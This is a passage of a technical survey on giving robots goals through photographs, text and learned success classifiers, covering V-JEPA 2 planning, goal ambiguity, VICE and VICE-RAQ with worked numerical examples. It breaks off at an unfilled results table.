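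The real-robot test used about three hours of random interaction with 20 objects, placed one at a time in a bin. To handle changes in daylight, the researchers randomly altered the colours of the training pairs, each made up of a first image and a later one. This made brightness part of the context, which addresses the dim-room problem when the whole attempt takes place in dim light but doesn't obviously help when a lamp comes on halfway through.

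The median distance from the object to its goal fell from 17.1 centimetres to 14.0, and was 11.5 for objects that the robot had never handled. These figures are weak evidence of an improvement because there were only ten attempts per condition and the results varied widely. A measurement on the camera images over 40 attempts shows a larger improvement, from 94 pixels to 57.

### Planning toward an image with V-JEPA 2

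RIG learned its encoder from the robot's own images and then trained a policy. Much recent work instead takes an encoder already trained on a lot of video, leaves it unchanged, and replaces the policy with a search. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. During training, patches of a video are hidden and the network predicts their features, which are the numbers the encoder outputs. Unlike an autoencoder, which has to reconstruct every pixel, a network that predicts features can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

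They then trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict how the features change when a robot arm moves. It learned from less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of robot-arm recordings, with no rewards, task names or success labels. Such a network is called a *world model* because it predicts the results of actions before the robot takes them.

The planner encodes the goal photograph into features z_g and looks for the actions a₁ … a_T that minimise

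cost = ‖P(a₁ … a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where P is the predicted features after those actions, s is the current position of the gripper and z is the current features. The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences, here over a grid of 16 by 16 patches with 1,408 features each. The search, known as the *cross-entropy method*, draws random action sequences, keeps those with the lowest cost, draws new ones near them, and repeats. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again. With 800 sequences per round and ten rounds, each action took 16 seconds.

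Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, running ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained by imitation that also accepts a goal image, after fine-tuning Octo on Droid.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
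| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The robot received three photographs for picking and placing. It spent four steps trying to match a picture of the object in the gripper, ten on a picture of the object near its destination, and four on the final scene. The extra pictures make the task easier and specify part of the route, which a single goal photograph leaves open. They may partly explain why the robot did better with the box in the full pick-and-place task than in grasping alone.

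The camera's position mattered too, because the model has to infer from the image which way "left" and "forward" are, and it makes errors when the robot's base is out of view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked for all their experiments.

### The successors of 2026

In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) changed the encoder's training to produce more detailed features for each part of the image. They report a 20-point higher success rate than V-JEPA 2-AC in grasping with a real robot.

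Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, kept the new encoder fixed and trained world models of up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 types of robot. They found that performance improved predictably with scale with V-JEPA 2.1 features but not with V-JEPA 2 features. Their planner gets only the final photograph. On a real Franka arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at picking and placing.

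In one of the simulated tasks, the robot arm must push an object and then return to its starting pose, so the first picture and the goal picture differ only in where the object is. No model trained with fewer than about 10²² arithmetic operations succeeded, even though any movement of the object toward its target counted as success.

A larger world model doesn't correct a misleading distance to the goal. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested five encoders on simulated arm tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. When the planner imagined five steps ahead, the distance to the goal ranked actions reliably only for targets five to ten steps away, and a predictor 81 times larger didn't extend this range. They then replaced the world model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, and the features with the true distances of the hand and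 objects from the target. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps away to twenty. A robot that has to reach around a mug to grasp its handle must first make a movement that brings the scene no closer to the photograph, and a short plan ends before the later movements that would.

RoboJEPA's gains from scale are compatible with this result. Its larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones at reaching around an obstacle until Zholus and colleagues trained them on longer predictions, and the planner looked further ahead on harder tasks.

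Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, give a simple example of the problem. A ball has to pass through a doorway into the next room, but a picture of the ball pressed against the wall beside the goal looks almost the same as the goal picture. Planning with the raw feature distance succeeded in 27 of 50 cases. They added a small network that adjusts the features so that later pictures from a successful attempt are closer to the goal than earlier ones, and success rose to 49 of 50. The adjustment requires practice attempts and a signal for success, so the photograph is no longer the only information about the task.

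*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis and measures distance along chains of neighbouring codes from the training data. For the farthest goals in a two-room task, this raised the success rate from 27% to 95%.

Another remedy is to add intermediate pictures, which *PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) generates from a written instruction with a video model. The system succeeded in 68.8% of attempts at four tasks on a real arm, whereas planning straight toward the final image never succeeded. The system also used a policy to suggest actions, and without those suggestions it succeeded in 55% of attempts.

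### Which differences cost reward

In RIG and in these planners, the user's photograph affects behaviour only through the encoder. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) notes that the planners' search ranks candidate actions by latent distance alone. RIG's reward also depends only on latent distance.

When images are compared by raw pixels, the penalty for a difference depends on its area and contrast. An autoencoder partly shares this bias, because a small object adds little to the reconstruction error and the code can omit it. The contextual version of RIG removes the penalty for colour differences by moving colour into the context. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises its features by object and reached 86.1% on simulated arm tasks with visual goals, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, or 58.3% with a better predictor.

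The user taking the picture does not see how much each difference from it will reduce the robot's reward. If the encoder gives an upright mug and an upside-down one nearly the same features, the robot loses almost no reward by leaving the mug upside down. If it gives morning light and lamplight very different features, a robot working in the evening toward a photograph taken in the morning loses reward that it cannot recover by moving the mug.

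## Which features of a goal photograph define the task

A user who photographs a mug on a coaster also records the lamplight, a newspaper on the table and the robot's arm at the edge of the frame. The user may care about none of these. Latent distance cannot determine which features matter to the user, because the encoder weights differences between pictures without any information about the task.

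Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Rearrangement*, give a formal account of the problem. Their robot has to bring a room from a starting state s₀ into any one of a set of acceptable states S\*. It never receives S\* itself. It receives a goal specification

g = φ(s₀, S\*)

where φ stands for the way of specifying the goal, such as a photograph, a sentence or a list of coordinates. The experimenter usually knows S\* and scores the robot against it. A robot with a photograph has one member of S\* and has to infer the rest.

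The inference can go wrong in two ways, and one photograph can cause both errors at once. If the robot treats the newspaper as required, its version of S\* leaves out states the user would accept. It also includes states the user would reject if the user wanted the spoon back in its drawer, which the photograph doesn't show.

### Visible but irrelevant

RoboCat is a Google DeepMind system in which one policy controls several types of robot arm and takes its task from a goal image. In *RoboCat*, Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) write that learning from visual goals is hard because images contain many details that may be unrelated to the desired behaviour, such as lighting or the positions of distractors (objects that play no part in the task). In *MUTEX*, Shah, Martín Martín and Zhu (2023) make the same point about goal images and videos, and add that policies that depend on such details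 generalise poorly.

Goal photographs often include the robot's own arm. In the RIG experiments, the arm's pose counted as part of the goal, which is reasonable for a reaching task but not for placing a mug on a coaster.

### Relevant but missing

Batra and colleagues point out that if some objects are out of view in the goal image, many placements of those objects are valid. Suppose a photograph of a tidy kitchen shows four closed drawers but not the spoon or the knife. Each utensil could be in any drawer, so 4² = 16 arrangements match the photograph.

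Batra and colleagues add that a goal image may limit the user's ability to ask for one object inside another. If the user opens a drawer to photograph the spoon in it, the picture shows an open drawer. A sequence of pictures can avoid this problem, and they suggest choosing the camera positions to remove the ambiguity. The robot still has to understand that the pictures show one state from several sides, and that the user opened the drawer only to show its contents.

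A goal photograph also doesn't show forces. A jar with its lid screwed tight can look the same from every camera angle as one with its lid resting on top.

A photograph also doesn't show whether the goal is a relation between objects or an exact position. Suppose it shows the mug on the coaster at (30, 20), in centimetres, and someone moves the coaster to (45, 12) before the robot starts. Putting the mug on the coaster now means placing it at (45, 12), but matching its position in the photograph means placing it on the bare table at (30, 20). A second photograph, with the mug on the coaster in a different place, would be evidence that the goal is the relation.

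### Choosing a better picture

Navigation researchers ran into the same problem when they asked robots to find the place shown in a photograph. In earlier tests, the photograph came from a random spot in the building and often showed a bare wall or a hallway. *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (Krantz, Lee and colleagues, 2022) instead requires each goal photograph to focus on one particular object, such as the user's own desk.

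They generated candidate pictures in a simulator, from half a metre to two metres away and at varying heights and angles, and kept those that passed two tests:

object coverage > 0.7

frame coverage > 0.0232 × (observable surface of the object) + 0.02

Object coverage is the share of the object's observable surface that the picture shows. Frame coverage is the share of the picture that the object fills. A plant with a surface of 0.5 square metres has to fill 3.2% of the picture, and a bed with a surface of 5 square metres has to fill 13.6%. For the average chair, 17 of 178 candidate pictures passed. Of the 5,347 objects in the training scenes, 3,667 had at least one acceptable picture.

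Krantz and colleagues also changed the definition of success. Earlier tests required the robot to reach the spot where the camera had stood. Theirs requires it to stop within 10 centimetres of any valid viewpoint near the object, so success no longer depends on where the camera stood. They also let the goal camera differ from the robot's, since a user would probably take the picture with another camera.

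The two thresholds measure how well a picture shows an object, not whether the object is unique. Pictures of four identical dining chairs would all pass, and only the surroundings could show which chair was the goal. The task was still hard to learn with ambiguity removed. A baseline network trained for 3.5 billion steps succeeded in 5.5% of validation attempts.

### What several pictures can rule out

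Another remedy is to supply several pictures that differ in everything irrelevant. Suppose there are eight irrelevant features with two values each: the lamp is on or off, the newspaper is there or not, and so on. Take a cautious learner that treats a feature as required if it is the same in every picture. If each feature is equally likely to take either value, independently in each picture, then n pictures all agree on it with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. The expected number of irrelevant features that still look required is therefore

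8 / 2ⁿ⁻¹

| Pictures | Irrelevant features that still look required, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 |

Five pictures rule out most of the eight features, leaving an average of 0.5 features. The chance that they rule out all eight is (15/16)⁸, or about 60%. Raising that chance above 95% takes nine pictures.

Real features are rarely so evenly balanced. If the lamp is on in nine pictures out of ten, a set of five pictures will all show it in the same state 59% of the time, and a set of twenty will 12% of the time.

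A feature can't be ruled out if it is the same in every picture. If the user takes every picture in the same kitchen, with the same camera and tablecloth, three of the eight features are constant, and the expected number of features not ruled out is 3 + 5/2ⁿ⁻¹. This is 3.3 with five pictures and 3.01 with ten, and it never falls below 3. The user has to notice a feature before deliberately varying it.

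Every picture shows a blue tablecloth and an upright mug, so a robot cannot tell from the successes alone that the upright mug matters and the tablecloth does not. Batra and colleagues suggest that a robot that learns the goal by exploring the finished room could also explore rooms that are not in the goal state, to learn which attributes are important.

A neural network doesn't follow the cautious rule exactly. It may ignore the tablecloth because its earlier training included thousands of them, or rely on the tablecloth because it is easy to detect. The calculation counts the questions the pictures leave open, and the network's earlier training and design determine how it resolves them.

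RoboCat's training uses this kind of variation. Bousmalis and colleagues define each task by its set of valid end states and treat the goal image as one example of a solved task, which the robot need not reproduce. The policy learns by imitating recorded attempts, each paired with a goal image. The image can be the last frame of the same attempt or, if the attempt succeeded, the last frame of another success at the same task. If an apple ends up in a bowl on the left while the goal image shows the bowl on the right, a policy that copied the bowl's position from the image would predict the wrong actions, so training discourages such copying. The method needs labels for which attempts succeeded, and Bousmalis and colleagues trained classifiers on human annotations to supply them.

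Each task had at least 100 evaluation attempts, each with a different goal image. After the model was fine-tuned on 500 demonstrations per task, a real arm put fruit into a bowl in 84% of attempts. However, all the robots worked in standardised cages with similar backgrounds, so the experiments provide little evidence about other backgrounds.

*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) trains a robot policy on recordings of both people and robots, and reports that the policy can act on goal images that show human hands where a gripper would be. In another demonstration, the goal image swaps the destinations of a glue stick and two pens, and the robot swaps them too, with no change to the network. The policy can therefore respond to a change in the arrangement of objects without needing the picture to look like the robot's own work.

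### Masks, objects and predicates

A mask limits the comparison to chosen pixels. In the earlier example of a 64-by-64-pixel image, a slightly dimmer room added 41 to the squared pixel distance, while a misplaced mug added 30. Suppose the mask keeps only the 120 pixels where the mug starts and where it should end up. Leaving the mug at its starting place still adds 30, but the dimmer light adds only 120 × 0.1² = 1.2, so the misplaced mug is now correctly treated as the larger error. However, drawing the mask requires already knowing that the task concerns the mug.

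The goal can also consist of statements about objects. Batra and colleagues give the example on(plate1, table1), a *predicate* that is either true or false of a state. For the mug, on(mug, coaster) still describes the goal after someone moves the coaster, and the lamp is irrelevant because no predicate includes it. Containment can be written as inside(spoon, drawer). The robot needs a program or a classifier to decide whether each predicate holds, and a designer still has to define "on".

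### Where words are less precise than pictures

Most users would rather write a sentence than a list of predicates. The sentence "put the mug on the coaster" leaves out the newspaper and the lamp, but Batra and colleagues note that language is typically underspecified too, with several final states that satisfy the same instruction.

A picture is often better than a sentence for specifying positions. Suppose "to the right of the plate" covers an area of 20 by 30 centimetres, or 600 one-centimetre squares. A photograph that locates the mug to the nearest centimetre picks out one of those squares. A sentence could do the same with measurements, but few people describe a dinner table that way. *CrayonRobo* (2025) observes that language instructions often convey spatial objectives poorly, and Shah and colleagues consider language too compact for tasks that need accurate descriptions.

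Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, studied what people leave out of instructions. Participants watched demonstrations of tasks and wrote the instructions they would give another person. Xu and Wu divided each task into manipulations, each with an action, an object and a destination, and calculated how many of these components an instruction mentioned and how many it specified directly.

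Two of their example instructions are for putting away a mug and a cup, a task with two manipulations and so six components. One sends the mug to "the bin on the left" and the cup to the one on the right. It mentions all six components but directly specifies only four, because the robot has to look at the scene to work out which bins are meant. The other, "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away", gives no destination and mentions only four.

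As tasks grew longer, people compressed their instructions more. Xu and Wu tested three robot policies on 120 tasks and found that the policies coped fairly well when they had to look around to identify an object or place. They did much worse when an instruction omitted part of the task or bundled several manipulations into one phrase. A photograph of the finished scene would show all the visible destinations, so it may be most useful for the long tasks that people describe least completely. But more information isn't always enough, since even with complete instructions, the policies were more reliable when they received one command at a time.

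### Experiments with pictures, words and both

MUTEX is a single policy that accepts a task in any of six forms, including a goal image and a written instruction. Shah and colleagues trained it on 100 simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each. They randomly chose which forms the policy received during training, so the training covered each form alone and in combination with others. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues, 2026) quotes its success rates as 61.6% with a goal image, 50.1% with text and 59.2% with both, so the policy did better with the image than with text, and adding text to the image did not help.

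Chatterjee and colleagues ran their own comparison in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. They used an existing policy called GR-MG, left its network unchanged, and gave it chains of one to five steps.

| Steps in a row | Picture and text | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 59.0% |
| 2 | 59.7% | 37.8% |
| 3 | 47.3% | 13.1% |
| 4 | 36.8% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 30.9% | 0.2% |

With text alone, if each step independently had a 59% chance of success, about 7% of five-step chains would succeed. The measured rate is 0.2%, so the later steps must have been much harder than the first. With pictures, the same calculation gives 21%, but the measured rate is 30.9%.

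The comparison probably overstates the general advantage of pictures, because GR-MG is designed to use a picture along with the instruction, and the text-only condition removes the picture. The comparison also doesn't test how well a user's photograph conveys what the user wants, because the user supplied only the instruction, and an image model generated the goal pictures from it and the current scene. The gain shows that this policy acts more reliably on a picture than on the sentence used to generate it.

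### Goal pictures made from an instruction

Chatterjee and colleagues' system generates each goal picture in three stages. It finds and masks the objects that have to move, predicts a second mask for where they should end up, and then generates an image of the new scene. During training, a penalty discourages changes outside the two masks. For a longer instruction, the system splits the task into steps and uses each generated picture as the starting point for the next, producing a series of *subgoal images*.

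The mask for the final position matters most. Without it, success fell from 73.1% to 60.1% for one step and from 30.9% to 3.5% for five steps. The system also beat Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro Image, whose pictures led to success rates of 63.3% and 4.4%. On a second simulated benchmark, made to resemble real robot scenes, Gemini did slightly better, with 12 successes in 96 attempts (12.5%) compared with the system's 10 in 96 (10.4%).

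To find out what makes a picture useful, they scored the output of nine image generators and compared the scores with the robot's success on single steps. Scores for choosing the right object had a rank correlation of 0.98 with success, compared with 0.92 for putting it in the right place and 0.03 for photorealism. Nine generators is a small sample, but the pattern was similar with a second policy and on the second benchmark.

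Generated pictures avoid much of the trouble with irrelevant features, because the image model starts from the robot's current view and should leave the lighting, clutter and camera position unchanged. To reduce the trouble further, *GIFT* gives the policy the difference between the features of the goal picture and those of the current image, which tends to cancel the features common to both. In tests of two tasks on a real arm in normal light, adding the generated picture raised success from 57% to 72% on the first task and from 37% to 43% on the second. In dim light, the rates rose from 33% to 52% and from 23% to 37%.

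A bad goal picture can lower the success rate below what a policy achieves without one. In CALVIN, pictures from an image editor without special training gave a one-step success rate of 50.3%, compared with 59.0% for text alone. *GIFT* reports a larger drop on one set of simulated tasks, where the policy succeeded in 84.7% of attempts without a goal picture, 89.5% with a good generated one and 50.4% with a degraded one. An image editor can also move the wrong object, and visual reward models confuse objects in the same way.

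Even a flawless image editor cannot recover a preference that the instruction omits. Given "put the mug on the table", it has to put the mug somewhere in the picture, and a policy that tries to match the picture exactly will aim for that spot even though the user never chose it.

### Asking the user

The robot's remaining option is to ask. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduces 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions to test whether language models can tell when to do so. Each pair has a clear instruction and an ambiguous one. For example, a robot in a kitchen with a ceramic mug and a glass mug is told to make coffee and pour it either "into a ceramic mug" or "into a mug".

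Ivanova and colleagues call an instruction ambiguous if some step in the plan allows several choices and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences. In 42% of the pairs, the right choice depends on personal preference, and they want the robot to always ask. In the rest, it depends on common sense or safety, and they want the robot to ask sparingly. For example, it shouldn't need to ask whether to wash the vegetables before making a salad.

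Several of the methods they tested use *conformal prediction*. The language model lists possible next actions and scores them, and the method keeps enough of them to include the correct one with a probability that the user sets. The robot carries out the action if only one is left, and asks if there are several. All the methods had difficulty with the dataset, and Ivanova and colleagues suspect that the probabilities a language model assigns to its outputs are a poor measure of its uncertainty. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, so newer models may do better. The tests also used only text, whereas a robot with a goal photograph would have to decide which visible features to ask about.

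The robot could ask its question with pictures. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, propose that a system that draws scenes from descriptions could respond to ambiguity by generating a varied set of images. After someone moves the coaster, a robot could similarly show the user one picture with the mug on the coaster and another with the mug at its old position on the bare table. The user's choice would settle whether the mug's relation to the coaster or its position on the table matters, but only because the robot had already identified that as the uncertain feature.

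## Success classifiers trained from examples, in VICE and VICE-RAQ

With enough success images, a designer can train a classifier instead of comparing the robot's view with a single goal photograph. The simplest recipe uses images of the finished task as positive examples and other images as negatives, and it gives the robot the reward

r(s) = log p(success | s)

where p is the classifier's output for the current camera image. Suppose the output is 0.001 when the mug is far from the coaster, 0.3 when it touches the rim and 0.97 when it is in place. The rewards are then −6.9, −1.2 and −0.03. Singh and colleagues note that log-probabilities often rise smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, so yes-or-no labels can produce a graded reward.

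A classifier can also accept outcomes that look different. In one task, a robot has to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. A goal photograph would require the robot to use one particular slot, but the success examples showed the book in different slots, and the trained robot usually chose the nearest.

The classifier takes the place of a person who would otherwise have to judge tens of thousands of images in a typical training run. (Eysenbach and colleagues later found a way to learn from success examples without a separate classifier.)

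### A score of 1.0 for a failed push

*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker, with a classifier's output as its reward. The robot learned to move its arm in a peculiar way that made the classifier output a success probability of 1.0, even though the object was not on the marker. The classifier's training images had not included failures of this kind.

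A classifier can learn the wrong rule. Suppose the designer collects 1,000 failure images by moving the arm at random. In nearly all of them, the arm is over the middle of the table and the object is close to where it started. The rule "the object is on the marker" separates these images from the successes, but the rule "the arm is not over the middle of the table" might too. Both rules could classify every training image correctly, and the designer could not tell which one the network had learned by testing it on more images from the same collection.

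Reinforcement learning then makes rare errors common. Suppose the classifier wrongly gives a high score to one in 1,000 of the states that the untrained robot reaches, while the robot succeeds in one in 100,000. The first 20,000 states will contain about 20 false positives and, on average, 0.2 real successes. The learning algorithm has no other information about success, so it makes the actions that led to the 20 false positives more likely. After enough practice, the robot may spend most of its time in such states, which would raise the classifier's error rate on the states the robot visits from 0.1% to more than half, although the classifier itself hasn't changed.

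Adding failure images helps only if they cover the states that the policy will reach. Singh writes that they would have to cover every part of the space that the robot could visit. The user would have had to foresee the peculiar arm movement to include images of it.

### Reward as the probability of an event

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, propose a method called VICE that collects the failure images during practice. It starts from a different interpretation of reward. At each step t, an event eₜ either happens or doesn't, for example "the mug is on the coaster". The reward is the logarithm of its probability:

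r(sₜ, aₜ) = log p(eₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ)

A probability is at most 1, so this reward is at most 0. The robot never has to observe the event. A vacuum-cleaning robot, for instance, gets no signal that a room is clean and can only estimate the probability that it is.

The designer also has to choose when the event should happen. Fu and colleagues offer three options, which they call queries. ALL means that the event should happen at every step, AT means at one specified step, and ANY means at least once. Suppose one policy gives the event a probability of 0.5 at each of three steps, while another gives it probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.95.

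| Probabilities at the three steps | ALL | AT step 3 | ANY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.95 | 0.0095 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The ALL query prefers the steady policy, and the other two prefer the policy that is nearly certain to succeed at the end. ALL multiplies the probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so it corresponds to the ordinary return with log p as the reward. ANY requires a different version of the Bellman equation:

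Q(s, a) = log [ p(e = 1 | s, a) + p(e = 0 | s, a) × E[exp V(s′)] ]

Here exp V(s′) is the probability that the event happens at some later step. The event either happens now or, if it doesn't, may still happen later.

ALL suits tasks such as balancing on a unicycle or avoiding collisions, and ANY suits tasks that only have to be completed once. The choice resembles the earlier one between rewarding time at the goal and rewarding the first arrival, and a set of success images doesn't determine it either.

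Fu and colleagues compared the queries on a simulated arm that throws a block at a target, using event probabilities written by hand. The average distance from the target was nearly the same, 0.59 with ALL and 0.61 with ANY. As expected, the closest approach was smaller with ANY (0.25) than with ALL (0.36), but the spread between trials was about 0.2. A second test, with a simulated running animal, shows a larger difference. However, the closest approach reported for ALL in that test (2.01) is greater than the average distance (1.33), which is impossible if both figures describe the same attempts.

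### The policy's own states as negatives

When nobody can write down the event probability, VICE learns it from success examples. The robot runs its current policy and records the states it reaches. The classifier then trains on the user's examples as positives and all the recorded states as negatives. The policy trains on the updated classifier's scores, and the cycle repeats. If the policy has found an arm position that scores highly without achieving the task, the next batch of negatives will contain many images of that position, and the position's score will fall.

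*SERL* (2024), a software package for training physical robots, compares the process to a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network produces fake images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Here the policy produces the states, and the classifier, or *discriminator*, learns to distinguish them from the user's examples.

The discriminator in VICE has a fixed form:

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a | s))

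The algorithm already knows π(a | s), the probability that the current policy chooses action a in state s, so the network has to learn only p, which represents the event probability. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D). Since D / (1 − D) = p / π, this equals

log p(s, a) − log π(a | s)

The left-hand term is higher for actions that are more likely to bring about the event. The other term is a bonus for unlikely actions, which keeps the policy from settling too early on one choice. If p is 0.6 and the policy chooses the action with probability 0.3, D is 0.67 and the reward is 0.69. If the policy later chooses it with probability 0.6, D falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0.

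The effect on false positives is easier to see without the actions. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of user examples and policy states, its best possible output is

D(s) = p_examples(s) / (p_examples(s) + p_policy(s))

where the two quantities on the right are the densities of s in the two collections, or simply the shares if there are only a few distinct states. Suppose every example shows the mug on the coaster, which we treat as one state, and the classifier initially gives a score of 0.99 to an arm position that hides the coaster.

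| Stage of training | Policy's share in the fooling position | Policy's share on the coaster | Score of the fooling position | Score of the coaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 0% | 0% | 0.99, with no data | 1 |
| The policy exploits the classifier | 60% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| The policy has begun to succeed | 10% | 50% | 0 | 0.67 |
| The policy matches the examples | 0% | 100% | no new data | 0.5 |

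Before practice, the fooling position appears in neither collection, so the formula gives 0/0 and the score depends on how the network generalises. Once the policy spends time there, the formula gives 0 / (0 + 0.6) = 0. The coaster keeps a positive score because the user's examples still include it. When the policy always reaches the coaster, its score is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

The policy can still learn from this score, because 0.5 on the coaster is higher than 0 elsewhere. But a discriminator output of 0.5 now means that the classifier can't distinguish the robot's results from the user's examples, not that the mug has an even chance of being on the coaster. A designer who set a success threshold of 0.95 would therefore reject every correct placement.

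In the bottom row, if the negatives come only from the current policy, they stop including images of the fooling position once the policy no longer visits it. The classifier may then gradually stop scoring that position as a failure. The policy may return to it, which would produce new negatives and lower the score again.

### Real successes among the negatives

VICE labels every state the policy reaches as negative, including real successes. When a success closely resembles the user's examples, the positive and negative labels balance, and the classifier gives it a score of one half. Successes that the examples don't cover have no positive labels to balance the negative ones, so their scores can fall below one half.

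Suppose the mug's handle points east in every example, and the robot leaves it pointing west 30% of the time. If the classifier can see the handle, the ideal score for the westward mug is 0 / (0 + 0.3) = 0, the same as for the arm position it misclassified as success. The user would accept the westward mug and reject the arm position, but the classifier has the same evidence about both. VICE therefore reduces scorer error by treating the examples as a complete account of success, which is a strong assumption about what the user wants.

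It also assumes that the proportions of the examples matter. Suppose 80 pictures show the mug at the centre of the coaster and 20 show it near the rim. If the policy always chooses the centre, the ideal scores are 0.8 / (0.8 + 1) = 0.44 for the centre and 0.2 / (0.2 + 0) = 1 for the rim. The higher reward at the rim leads the policy to place the mug there more often, until about one placement in five is near the rim. A user who photographed the rim only for variety might not want this.

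Real networks don't follow the formula exactly. They give similar scores to similar images, which raises the westward mug's score if its handle is a small detail in the image. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their justification for the discriminator is approximate, because it ignores how the distribution of visited states changes as the policy changes. As a result, the negatives are a biased sample for the intended model.

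### VICE against a fixed classifier and the true reward

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks, with five training runs per task. In the maze task, a point moves to a goal, and the user supplies 1,000 success states. In the ant task, a four-legged robot crawls to a spot three metres away, and the user supplies 500. In the pusher task, an arm pushes a cylinder to a target, and the user supplies 10,000. The maze policy uses images from an overhead camera, the pusher policy also uses camera images, and the ant policy uses joint angles and coordinates.

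They compared VICE with the simple recipe, whose classifier took its negatives from a random policy, and with a ground-truth reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside it. The table gives the average final distance from the goal, so lower is better.

| Task and query | Fixed classifier | VICE | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze, ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
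| Ant, ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant, ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.61 |
| Pusher, ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pusher, ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The ant made little progress with the fixed classifier, finishing at a distance of 2.71 from a target that was three metres away at the start. With the ANY query, it finished farther away than it started. This task used no camera, so a classifier can fail as a reward even when it receives exact coordinates.

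VICE also beat the true reward on the ant and pusher tasks, although the true reward has no false positives. The true reward is sparse, while the learned event probability can rise gradually as the robot gets closer to the goal. The ant's results with the true reward varied widely, averaging 1.61 with a spread of 1.35. On the pusher task, VICE performed about as well as a hand-written reward based on the distances between the arm, the cylinder and the target. In the maze, the true reward did best.

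Success states are easy to collect in a simulator. Setting up and photographing 10,000 of them on a real table, at ten seconds each, would take a person about 28 hours. The original VICE also needed millions of practice steps, and its success examples had to include the action taken in each state, which a photograph doesn't show.

### Asking about the highest score

Singh and colleagues address all three problems with VICE-RAQ (RAQ stands for reinforcement learning with active queries). They use an off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic, which needs far less practice. They draw the classifier's negatives from the whole replay buffer, so images of an old exploit remain available after the policy stops using it. The user's photographs have no actions attached, so the algorithm samples the missing actions from the current policy.

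To reduce the number of examples, the robot occasionally shows the user an image from its own practice and asks whether it is a success. It chooses the state with the highest predicted probability of success among those recorded since the last question:

k = argmax over t of log p(success | sₜ)

Active learning methods more often choose the state about which the classifier is most uncertain. A standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.06 when p is 0.99. The entropy is 0 for the classifier's output of 1.0 in the pushing robot example, so this rule would choose the exploit last.

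The uncertainty rule did not work very well when Singh and colleagues tried it. The rule is meant to make the classifier accurate everywhere, but the robot mainly needs protection from false positives, which occur only in states with high scores. Failures are also plentiful, so confirming that another doubtful state is a failure usually adds little.

The answers affect RAQ and VICE-RAQ differently. RAQ on its own trains an ordinary classifier and adds both kinds of answer to its training set, so a "no" directly corrects a false positive. In VICE-RAQ, a "no" changes nothing because the state is already labeled negative. A "yes" adds the state to the success examples, which offsets the negative label that VICE gave it.

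Even one confirmation can raise a state's score substantially. Suppose the user starts with 80 examples, all with the mug's handle pointing east, and then confirms one image with the handle pointing west. Westward mugs now make up 1/81 of the examples, or 1.2%. If they make up 100 of the 20,000 states in the buffer, or 0.5%, their ideal score rises from 0 to 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.005) = 0.71. The score will fall again as the robot leaves the mug in that position more often, unless the user confirms more such images.

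Singh and colleagues also smooth the classifier with *mixup*, which blends two training images and their labels, so that a mixture of 30% success image and 70% failure image has the label 0.3. This discourages sudden jumps in the classifier's output from 0 to 1, which would bring back the problem of sparse reward. In simulation, mixup greatly improved performance at opening a door and picking up a ball but slightly reduced it at pushing a mug.

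### Mugs, cloth and books

The simulated tests started with only ten success images per task. VICE-RAQ opened the door in nearly every run, while training with the fixed classifier or the true sparse reward failed in almost every run. Without the questions, VICE opened the door in only some runs.

The physical tests used a Sawyer arm that worked from camera images alone, with 80 success examples per task. The arm had to push a mug completely onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box without wrinkles, and put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. Each success rate in the table comes from ten trials.

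| | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
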